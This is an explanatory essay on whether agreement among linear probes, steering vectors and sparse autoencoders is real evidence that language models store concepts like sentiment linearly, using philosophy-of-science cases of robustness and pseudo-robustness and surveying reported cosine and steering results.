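# When Agreement Between Interpretability Methods Reflects a Shared Assumption

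## What do probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders assume?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of their work involves looking for concepts, such as finding out whether and where a language model records the sentiment of a film review. They often use one of three methods. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from the network's internal numbers. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to those internal numbers to change the model's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that breaks the internal numbers down into a large set of candidate concepts. When two or three of these methods agree, researchers often count that as confirmation, but how much it confirms depends on what the methods have in common.

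### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual picture, in which a direct path called the residual stream runs from the first layer to the last, and each layer reads the current list at every position and writes a change back into it. The model uses the final list to compute probabilities for the next token.

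An activation, written h, is the list of numbers at one layer for one token position. It often has thousands of entries, and a list with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space. An activation can reflect only the text up to its own position. In Jørgensen and Hansen's example, the model cannot distinguish the "bar" in "The bar closes at 4" from the "bar" in "The bar is made of metal" when it reaches that word, because the words that settle the meaning come later. By choosing a layer and a position, a researcher therefore decides how much of the text and the processing the activation can reflect.

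A direction in this space is an arrow w from the origin. The dot product w·h multiplies the lists w and h entry by entry and adds up the results. It measures how far the point h lies along w, and the measure is exact if w has length one.

### Positive sentiment, three ways

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) built short prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Each prompt paired one of 85 adjectives with one of 8 verbs, both positive or both negative. They recorded the activation at the adjective in small models such as GPT-2.

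A linear probe for sentiment computes, for each activation,

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the estimated probability that the word is positive, w is a list of d weights and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for the positive examples and near 0 for the negative ones. The points where w·h + b = 0 form a flat boundary between "positive" and "negative", at right angles to w. Tigges and colleagues scaled w to length one and took it as the sentiment direction.

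An accurate probe shows that information can be read from the model, but not that the model uses it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the literature often conflates the two claims. A probe's accuracy also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes that classified discs as black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes that classified them as "my disc" or "your disc" reached 99%.

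The simplest steering vector needs no training at all. With μ₁ for the average activation on positive examples and μ₀ for the average on negative ones, the difference-in-means vector is

v = μ₁ − μ₀,

and steering replaces each activation h with

h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. Tigges and colleagues started from an enthusiastic review and added larger and larger negative multiples of their sentiment direction. The continuations became increasingly hostile but stayed mostly coherent. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering software EasySteer, steered a model toward positive sentiment. When they asked it to comfort Alice, whose dog had died, it called the loss a "very special and joyful occasion".

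Subtraction cancels whatever the positive and negative examples share, so the choice of examples determines the vector. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) therefore define each direction by a concept paired with its opposite, because honesty against deception may give a different vector from honesty against tact. They generated about two million short stories for 1,036 such pairs and used each resulting vector both to detect its concept and to steer towards it. Detecting a concept took far less data than finding a stable direction. With 8 stories per side, the vectors already separated unseen stories well (a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 across models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But two vectors for the same pair, each built from its own 8 stories per side, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means they point the same way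 and 0 means they are at right angles. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93.

A sparse autoencoder starts from activations on large amounts of ordinary text. It has an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·S(z)

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ. Each column of W_dec is one learned direction d_j, so ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength z_j, plus a constant. An SAE feature is a direction together with the encoder's rule for its strength. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second is the sparsity pressure, weighted by λ. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used the sum of the entries of z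 for S(z), while the SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen studied count the entries above zero and also set any value below a learned threshold to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and the SAEs learned between 512 and 131,072 features.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't use sentiment labels, so if it yields a feature that is active on praise, someone still has to find and name that feature. Jørgensen and Hansen regard an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are not yet known, since each row of the encoder has the form w·h + b. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts by scoring how well a feature's activity predicted the tag. In EasySteer, the user searches written descriptions of features, picks one, and uses that feature's decoder column as the steering vector. *A Comparative Analysis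 of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) also treats decoder columns as a source of steering vectors, alongside mean differences.

Jørgensen and Hansen steer with an SAE by fixing the strength of feature j at a value α, decoding, and adding back whatever part of h the SAE had failed to rebuild. Because the decoder is linear, all the other terms cancel and the new activation is

h + (α − z_j)d_j.

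This is the steering formula again, with a strength that varies from token to token.

Sentiment fits the SAE format a little awkwardly, though. When Tigges and colleagues sorted tokens from web text along one of their sentiment directions, words that GPT-4 labelled negative dominated one end and positive words the other, with a broad neutral middle. An SAE feature's activation cannot fall below zero, so a single feature could cover the whole range only by being active on nearly every token. The loss penalises this, so a pair of features, one for positive sentiment and one for negative, would usually incur a smaller penalty.

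### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea behind all three methods has a name. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature of the input has its own direction W_i and the activation is the sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where x_i is the strength of feature i. Only this last step has to be linear. Working out that a review is sarcastic may take any amount of nonlinear computation in earlier layers, so long as the result ends up as a position along an arrow.

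The linear representation hypothesis claims that networks store concepts as linear directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form, which they trace to a 2024 essay by Smith. The weak form holds that some of the features a network uses are linear directions, and the strong form holds that all of them are, though many researchers would accept nearly all. A single clear counterexample refutes the strong form as Smith states it, and researchers have reported several, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak form is very hard to refute, because its defender can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the features claimed to be linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim limited to one model, one layer, one concept and one body of text. By that standard, agreement among methods about sentiment in GPT-2 could at most support a claim about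 how that model represents sentiment.

They also counted the papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", and found five by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. A substantial fraction of the work they reviewed invokes the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it.

The idea is still worth taking seriously because later layers read activations through matrix multiplication, so a neuron begins by computing a weighted sum of the entries of h. If the network stores sentiment along one direction, a neuron with matching weights can detect it in a single step. Elhage and colleagues concede that networks with several layers can store and retrieve information nonlinearly, but they expect this to be generally inefficient.

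A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues propose that the network uses more directions than it has dimensions by making them almost perpendicular, which they call superposition. The directions then interfere, so each active concept also produces a weak false signal for others. These signals stay small if few concepts are active at once, and a nonlinear step such as ReLU can remove much of what remains. The researchers showed the effect in toy networks that had five features and only two dimensions to store them in. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were often active together, but stored more than two when each was rarely active.

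Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many features, m, can be stored in d dimensions and still be read linearly. Suppose at most k features are active at a time, each with a strength of at most 1, and any two of the unit-length feature directions have a dot product smaller than ε/k in absolute value. The other active features can then change the reading of any one feature by at most k times ε/k, which is ε. For fixed ε, random directions meet this condition once d is on the order of k² log m. If k is also fixed, m can grow exponentially with d, so doubling the dimensions squares the number of features the construction can hold. They also proved that linear reading requires d to grow almost with the square of k, whereas nonlinear reading needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

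These arguments show that linear storage would be convenient and that networks would have room for it, but not that trained networks store their concepts this way. As Lee and colleagues point out, the formal derivations of linear structure apply to the last layer. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch.

Garg and colleagues also split the hypothesis into two claims that earlier work had often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of concept directions, and steering needs this. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers the strength of a concept, and a probe needs this. An SAE needs both because it has a decoder and an encoder. The direction that represents a concept may differ from the direction that reads it. Suppose a network with two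 dimensions stores "happy" along (1, 1) and "cat" along (1, 0). Adding (1, 1) increases "happy" without changing "cat". The weights (0, 1) read "happy" without interference from "cat", since they give 1 for "happy" and 0 for "cat". The two directions are 45 degrees apart, and each is correct for its purpose. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, so measuring the angle between them requires an extra choice of geometry.

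SAEs also depend heavily on a separate assumption, sparsity. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of strengths can add up to the same activation, and the sparsity pressure selects among them by favouring those with few active directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes sparsity part of the hypothesis itself: the activation is Az, where the columns of A are the directions and at most K entries of z are nonzero. It proves that if the inputs combine the features in enough different ways, this description is essentially unique, and any exact alternative with fewer directions must use at least twice as many of them on some input. In the paper's example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save space with the single word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to mention a tree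 on its own. The theorem assumes that a sparse description exists. Probes and differences of means don't need that assumption, and can read a concept that is active on every token just as well as one that is active on one token in a million.

### What each method takes for granted

| Assumption | Linear probe | Difference-in-means steering vector | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight directions | Yes: reads position along w | Yes: moves activations along v | Yes: rebuilds activations from directions d_j |
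| One direction per concept | Yes, for a yes-or-no probe | Yes, for each contrast | No, though users often pick one feature to stand for a concept |
| Sparse activity | No | No | Yes: the loss enforces it |
| Additive intervention | No: it only reads | Yes | Only when researchers steer with it |
| Human labels or contrast prompts | Yes: labels | Yes: contrasting examples | Not in training, but yes when someone names or selects features |
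| Activations are the right place to look | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three methods presuppose straight directions, and only the SAE presupposes sparsity. All three also start from activations, usually at one layer.

The second row can be tested directly for sentiment. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 events in eight styles, from formal to child-friendly, for 3,536 texts in all. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, they subtracted the negative activation from the positive one for each pair and averaged the differences into a shared sentiment direction. On events left out of that calculation, the average difference closely matched the shared direction, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. In individual pairs, however, removing the shared direction left 83 to 91% of the length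 of the typical difference, and part of the remainder tracked tone and audience. When Du and colleagues steered Llama along the leftover tone components, the steered text won 92.8% of blind comparisons for the target tone, and the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of outputs. The shared direction therefore captures what positive sentiment has in common across styles but misses much of what changes in a particular sentence. This is evidence against one direction per concept, but not against linear encoding, because Du and colleagues described the leftover structure with flat subspaces too.

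Additive intervention assumes that roughly the same vector works wherever it is added. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Earlier work on these sets had found that steering succeeds for some behaviours and fails for others. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, because their average then represented each pair better. Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly.

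Tigges and colleagues found that models collect information about sentiment at tokens that have no sentiment of their own, such as commas and the word "movie". When they removed the sentiment direction everywhere, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Removing it only at the commas reduced that accuracy by 36%. Any number of methods applied only to the emotional words would have missed the information at these other tokens.

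All three methods can return only directions. Subtracting two averages gives a direction for any two groups of points whose averages differ, training a probe gives a set of weights whatever the labels are, and an SAE produces a dictionary of directions from any set of activations. Tests on new text can show that a particular direction works badly, but the form of the answer is fixed before anyone looks at the data. Tigges and colleagues compared the sentiment directions from five procedures, including a probe and a difference of means, found them very similar, and took this as a sign that all five were noisy approximations of one true direction. They may have been, but the procedures also used the same activations and could only produce directions. If a probe, a steering vector and an SAE feature all give the same direction for positive sentiment, their agreement may show only which direction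 fits best, not that the network stores sentiment along it.

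## When does agreement between methods count as evidence?

Scientists often trust a result more when different methods produce it, and philosophers call such a result robust. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared several unrelated ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and took their agreement as strong evidence that molecules exist. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this kind of reasoning an argument from coincidence. If there were no molecules, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for so many different measurements to arrive at the same number, so molecules probably exist.

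*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) gives a simple mathematical reason to trust agreement between independent methods. If each of m methods fails with probability p, and their errors are independent, then they all fail together with probability p^m. Three such methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only one time in a thousand. A chain of reasoning, by contrast, becomes less reliable as it gets longer, because every step has to succeed. If each of twenty steps is 95% reliable, the whole chain has only about a 36% chance of containing no error.

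The calculation for parallel methods depends on their errors being independent. If one error would mislead all three methods, the chance that they all fail is still one in ten, however many methods a researcher adds. Wimsatt warned that this kind of agreement creates an illusion of robustness, or pseudo-robustness, because the methods seem independent but rely on the same questionable step. Psychologists had already found this problem in their tests, where scores for different traits can correlate simply because they come from the same kind of test. Wimsatt thought even the best investigators could miss such failures for a long time.

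### Three cases of a shared step

In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, a pouch of folded membrane that Fitz-James named the mesosome in 1960. According to Stegenga and Menon, Fitz-James preserved cells with several techniques, examined them with light and electron microscopes, and claimed to see mesosomes in living bacteria by using a special stain. Biochemists then purified mesosomes and were still trying to work out their function in the 1970s. One theory was that mesosomes attached the cell's DNA to its membrane and divided in two to separate the copies of the DNA.

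Most of this evidence came from samples that biologists had prepared with chemical fixatives. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls examining cells without them. Around 1967 Nanninga began to study the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* by freeze-fracturing, which means freezing living cells, breaking them open in a vacuum and making a metal replica of the broken surface. The replicas showed no mesosomes. When Nanninga treated the cells with the fixative osmium tetroxide before freezing them, mesosomes appeared. Only the fixative had changed, so it was the likely cause. Conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility, but most biologists eventually accepted that mesosomes were artefacts. According to the philosopher Robert Hudson, whom Stegenga and Menon cite, a single method that biologists considered more reliable mattered more to them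 than the number of methods that agreed.

Finding the shared error removed the evidence for mesosomes, but it didn't show that bacteria never contain similar structures. In *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026) froze unfixed cells of a different species, imaged them in three dimensions, and found folds in the inner membrane that resemble mesosomes. This doesn't make the old pictures better evidence, because the fixative could have produced them whether or not the living cells had any folds.

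Stegenga and Menon also describe a case in which the conclusion was right. Dead, virulent pneumonia bacteria contain a substance that can turn harmless live ones virulent. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty had six kinds of evidence that this substance was DNA. Its proportions of chemical elements, absorption of ultraviolet light, molecular weight and movement in an electric field all matched DNA's. An enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated the substance, while enzymes that break down protein and RNA had no effect.

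Critics replied that the real cause might be a trace of protein. The chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5% protein, and the enzymes might have failed to reach protein surrounded by DNA. All six kinds of evidence came from material purified in the same way, so another test of the same sort would not have answered the critics. Biologists now accept that the substance was DNA, but the evidence in 1944 was pseudo-robust because it depended on a purification step that the critics had some reason to doubt.

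Mathematical models can share a questionable assumption too. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all give the same result, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Biologists had many such models of group selection, which is natural selection between groups rather than between individuals. It can favor a trait that harms the individuals that carry it if groups with the trait leave more new groups. In the models, group selection was possible but had a significant effect only under extreme conditions, and by the mid-1970s most biologists had concluded from this that it hardly mattered in nature.

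Michael Wade then tried it with flour beetles. Hey (2011) describes the design in *Meta-heuristic Strategies in Scientific Judgment*. Wade set up 192 populations of 16 adults each, in four sets of 48, and counted the adults after 37 days. He founded the next 48 populations from the largest ones in one set, from the smallest in another, and from randomly chosen ones in a third. In the control set, each population founded only its own successor. By the third generation, the populations selected for large size averaged over 40 more adults than the control, and by the fifth, over 100 more. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

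These results led Wade to review twelve of the models in 1978. He identified five assumptions, of which every model made at least three and five models made all five. One was that migrants from all groups enter a single pool, mix at random and settle new sites from there. This makes the mathematics easier, but it removes most of the differences between groups in every generation, and group selection needs those differences. Another was that large groups send out no more migrants than small ones. Wimsatt points out that the modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so a common wish to see it fail cannot explain the pattern. He blames a habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals.

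Wimsatt calls all five assumptions incorrect, but the beetle experiment could not show that much. Wade's populations were completely isolated from one another, and Hey notes that the models also favoured group selection under strong isolation. The experiment therefore shows only that group selection can be powerful in a laboratory. Wade's review is what shows that the models' agreement was poor evidence about nature. Biologists still disagree about how much group selection matters there.

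### When are two pieces of evidence independent?

Stegenga and Menon give conditions under which agreement is certain to add support. Let H be the hypothesis, and let E₁ and E₂ be two pieces of evidence. Each has to raise the probability of H on its own, and two equations have to hold:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H)

The vertical bar means "given that". If we already knew whether H was true, learning one piece of evidence would not change how much we expected the other. A shared error typically makes the second equation false. Suppose bacteria have no mesosomes, but a fixative creates them. Once one microscope shows mesosomes in fixed cells, we should expect the next microscope to show them too.

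When all the conditions hold, the strengths of the two pieces of evidence multiply. The usual measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Multiplying the odds on H before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Each ratio is greater than 1, so the two pieces together support H more than either does alone.

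Agreement between methods can fail to support a conclusion even when the methods rely on different materials or theories, though many philosophers have thought such differences sufficient. Stegenga and Menon show this with an invented murder case. Half the suspects come from La Jolla, a district of San Diego, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each trait, so either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to one third, even though the laboratory methods for hair and blood have nothing important in common. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't claim that such cases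 are frequent in science.

Nearly all methods share some background theory, but this weakens the evidence from their agreement only when the theory is controversial. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, but physicists are so sure of wave optics that nobody would blame it for a false agreement. In interpretability, the assumption that the software records activations correctly is usually harmless. The assumption that networks store concepts along straight directions is controversial, at least as a claim about all concepts, because researchers have reported counterexamples.

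When someone concludes that a concept is linearly encoded because three linear methods agree, the conclusion is the same claim as the assumption the methods share. Biologists who believed in mesosomes assumed that fixatives leave membranes unchanged and concluded that bacteria contain these pouches, which is a separate claim.

Even when the conditions hold, Stegenga and Menon claim only that agreement adds some support, and they doubt that this is the special boost many scientists expect. They also concede that researchers often can't tell whether the two equations hold.

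### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), argues that some of the best examples of robust results do not satisfy the second equation. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed grains of *Clarkia pulchella* pollen jiggling in water. He then saw the same motion in other pollens and in powdered minerals. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. Perrin cited these experiments to support Einstein's explanation that moving molecules in the liquid push the particles around.

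Suppose that this explanation is false and that the motion comes from a vital force in living matter. Seeing the motion in one kind of pollen would then make seeing it in the next kind much more likely, so the experiments are not independent given that Einstein was wrong. Perrin was still right to count them. In Schupbach's view, they counted because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Seeing the motion in other pollens ruled out the idea that the unusual shape of *Clarkia* grains caused it, and seeing it in minerals ruled out the vital force.

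Schupbach states the requirement formally. Let E be the earlier results, R the new one, and H′ a rival explanation. Both H and H′ have to explain E, and they have to compete, either because they cannot both be true or because accepting H′ would leave H with nothing to explain. The new method then has to separate them:

P(R | H and E) ≈ 1 and P(R | H′ and E) ≈ 0.

When H and H′ cannot both be true, ruling out H′ supports H more if H′ was plausible at the start and fitted the earlier results well. The methods can be almost identical, as Brown's experiments were, as long as they differ in a way that would change the result if H′ were true.

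Stegenga and Menon accept that a rival explanation can connect two pieces of evidence in this way. They reply that evidence meeting all their conditions is guaranteed to add support, but evidence that fails one may still do so for another reason. The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. The second equation often fails because a rival explanation predicts all the reports, and under Schupbach's criterion, researchers should look for a method that would give a different result if that rival were true.

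By this criterion, agreement among interpretability methods has some value. Successful steering counts against the idea that a model stores information about sentiment but never uses it. A matching SAE feature makes it less likely that the researcher's labels created the direction, because SAEs train without labels. But all three methods could return similar directions even if the network stored sentiment along a curve, so their agreement does little to rule that out.

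### Does it matter why the methods agree?

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for some experiments but argues that it fails for many scientific models. Suppose two climate models represent cloud formation in incompatible ways, and both imply that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 2 °C. A fact about the real climate cannot by itself explain why two computer programs agree. For the explanation to work, both models must also be adequate for the question, and not just by luck. If the treatment of clouds affects the answer, at most one of the models can be adequate in that sense, so the explanation fails. If it doesn't, the models were bound to agree, and running the second could not have ruled anything out.

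Harris compares the models to people questioned about a murder. In Room A, only one person saw it, the detective doesn't know who, and there is no reason to suspect collusion. As more people name the same suspect, the detective should become more confident because the witness is more likely to be among them, even though most of them can only be guessing or lying. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and all have committed to giving the same answer, so the answers after the first add no evidence. Harris concludes from cases like Room A that what matters is that models agree, not why they agree.

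That goes too far, because the reason for the agreement in Room B is what makes it worthless. Harris's condition for Room A, that the detective has no reason to suspect collusion, already concerns why the answers agree. Agreement in Room A also counts as evidence only if the witness is in the room. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, make the equivalent point about models of neighbourhood segregation. If a result holds however far the simulated residents can see, that is a reason to believe it of real cities only if one of the models might be correct. If a network stores a concept along a curve, none of the three linear methods describes it correctly, so their agreement is not evidence, just as agreement in a room without the witness is not.

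Harris's objection to Schupbach has less force for interpretability, since probes, steering vectors and SAEs take their data from a real network and their assumptions don't contradict one another. Ryan O'Loughlin's objection, which Harris also discusses, is more of a problem. Climate models differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to say which rival explanation their agreement rules out. A probe and an SAE likewise differ in their labels, training data and training objectives. Nanninga avoided this problem by changing only the fixative.

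### Working out the odds

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the strength of the evidence depends on the methods being independent. Suppose the hypothesis is that a language model encodes sentiment linearly at a certain layer, and the starting odds are even, 1 to 1. Each of three methods reports a sentiment direction with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. The first report multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which makes them 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

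If the methods are independent in Stegenga and Menon's sense, the second and third reports each multiply the odds by 3 again, which brings them to 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if the methods are like the people in Room B, so that whenever one reports a direction the others do too, three reports are as probable as one: 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. The odds then stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. A researcher who multiplied anyway would put the chance of being wrong at about 4% instead of 25%. The evidence still favours the hypothesis, which began at 50%.

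A discriminating test is one that the hypothesis should usually pass and its rival should usually fail. If we add one whose probability of passing is 0.8 when sentiment is linearly encoded and 0.1 when it is not, a pass multiplies the odds by 8, from 3 to 1 up to 24 to 1, or a probability of 96%. That raises the odds almost as much as two more independent methods would have. A failure would count against the hypothesis. Its probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9, so it would reduce the odds to 2 to 3, or 40%.

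The figure of 0.1 has to apply to cases where sentiment is not linearly encoded but all three methods have reported a direction. If the test also relied on straight directions, its probability of passing in those cases might be close to 0.8. A pass would then leave the odds at about 3 to 1.

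## How closely do the three methods agree in practice?

Two interpretability methods can agree about a concept in three ways. They can find nearly the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity. They can flag the same texts as containing the concept. Or their vectors can change the model's behaviour in the same way when used for steering. Papers often report only one of these, and agreement in one way doesn't guarantee agreement in the other two.

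Linear probes and difference-in-means vectors built from the same labelled examples agree most closely. They usually flag the same texts and often point in similar directions, although one may steer much better than the other. SAE features agree with them only partly. A feature picked using labelled examples detects the concept almost as well as a probe, but a feature picked by its written label often doesn't, and researchers can rarely use a steering vector to find the labelled feature. Steering vectors trained by gradient descent can have similar effects to the others even when they are almost at right angles to them.

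### How one kind of agreement can occur without the others

Suppose a network stores happiness along the first axis of a two-dimensional space and exclamation marks along the second. Every happy review in the data also has exclamation marks and lies at (3, 3), while all other reviews lie at (0, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) and a probe with weights (0, 1) can flag the same reviews, even though their directions have a cosine of 0. Steering would distinguish them, since adding (1, 0) makes the text happier and adding (0, 1) only adds exclamation marks.

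Something similar happens in real models. The 8-story vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues, for example, detected their concepts well but often pointed in quite different directions. Conversely, a probe and an SAE feature may share a direction but have different thresholds, so that the probe flags mild approval while the feature is active only on very enthusiastic praise.

A vector can also change behaviour as expected without representing the expected concept. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) describes a subspace in three language models that could steer wrong arithmetic answers towards correct ones, so it seemed to represent truth. On new examples, a probe trained to read the truth from the subspace did no better than chance, while a probe for the model's own answer was always right.

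Equal detection scores are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. If two classifiers each label 94% of texts correctly, they must agree on at least 88% but may disagree on the other 12%, and those may be the interesting cases.

### What cosine would chance produce?

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Activations in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that many of these experiments use, have 2,304 entries, so two random directions typically have a cosine about 0.02 above or below zero. But someone looking for an SAE feature that matches a steering vector compares the vector with every feature and keeps the best match. Among 16,384 random directions, the best match typically has a cosine a little under 0.1. A cosine of 0.08 would be surprising for a pair chosen in advance but is unremarkable after a search of that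 size.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, set a higher bar that covers every pair of features in an SAE at once. For F features in D dimensions, their threshold is

√(12 ln F / D),

which is 0.24 for their Gemma-2-2B SAE. This is a cautious figure. An SAE of that size has about 65,000 features and therefore about two billion pairs, but if the directions were random, even the largest of those two billion cosines would be only about 0.13.

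All these figures assume that directions are spread evenly through the space, and real activations are not. They vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along most others. If someone splits a set of texts into two groups at random and subtracts the averages, the result will lie mostly along the directions of large variation, and so will the result of another, unrelated split. If λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction, the typical size of the cosine between two such vectors is roughly

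√(Σλ_i²) / Σλ_i.

With equal variances, this is again 1/√d. If all the variation were spread equally across 25 directions, it would be 0.2, about ten times the value for random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

A stricter baseline therefore has to use real activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which evaluates 23 steering methods and baselines, includes a control that randomly splits the training examples before computing a difference in means. The control keeps the texts, with their lengths and topics, but removes their connection with the concept. It also removes any connection between the concept and an accidental feature of the data, such as the exclamation marks above, so it can't reveal that kind of error. Vectors for other concepts, built from the same templates, would be a better check for that.

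Low cosines also need a baseline, because noise alone can cause them. If two vectors each have cosine c with the same true direction and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is only about c². The 8-story vectors have cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 with each other, so each would have a cosine of 0.62 to 0.69 with the direction it estimates. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors from two halves of their full set of 1,000 stories per side, the cosine was above 0.99. Before concluding that two methods disagree, a researcher should check how closely each method's own vectors match when it is rerun on new data.

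### Probes and differences in means

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four models towards ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco. They used the same 200 pairs of sentences to train the probes and to compute the mean differences. The probe and mean-difference vectors tended to point in similar directions, and the researchers thought the shared data was the likely reason. The mathematics of the two methods also makes their vectors more similar. SAE edits pointed in directions somewhat similar to both.

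Bhalla and colleagues also tried the logit lens, which passes an activation through the model's final output matrix to see which next words it makes more likely. Edits made this way were nearly at right angles to the SAE edits, even on topics where both succeeded. The researchers suggest that probes, mean differences and SAEs may all be biased towards information about the text so far, and the lens towards the next word. A shared bias could explain why the first three agree, whether or not they found the concept the model uses. The angles are an imperfect comparison, though, because an edit made through an SAE or a lens includes the error from rebuilding the activation, which affects the angle.

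*AxBench* (2025) provides the most useful comparison of detection with steering, testing both on the same concepts. It takes the concepts from written labels of SAE features, so each concept already has a designated feature. Language-model judges give each steered answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

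| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Probes and mean differences detected concepts equally well, but mean differences steered more than twice as well, so the detection scores did not predict the difference in steering.

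All four steering scores are low, and the set-up seems to matter a lot. On a similar scale, Scherbakov and colleagues' difference-in-means vectors averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 at the best layer and strength for each model. They had far more examples of each concept than most studies use, and their prompts were already about the concept's theme.

The pattern also varies by model. Liu and colleagues steered two models on questions where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Without steering, Gemma-2-2B succeeded 41% of the time. Steering with a probe direction barely changed that (42%), but steering with a difference in means raised it to 60%. On Llama-2-7B, which started at 38%, the two methods worked almost equally well, reaching 65% and 64%.

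### SAE features and labelled directions

Liu and colleagues also measured the angles between SAE features and probe directions, for sentiment among other tasks. They ranked the features with four statistics, such as how much a feature's average activity differs between positive and negative texts. The cosine with the probe direction fell roughly exponentially with rank, and the features closest to that direction were consistently near the top. An SAE trained without labels therefore contains features that line up with a probe, and researchers can find them using labelled examples. This agreement is real, but the ranking and the probe used the same activations, so any peculiarity of the texts that produced them would affect both.

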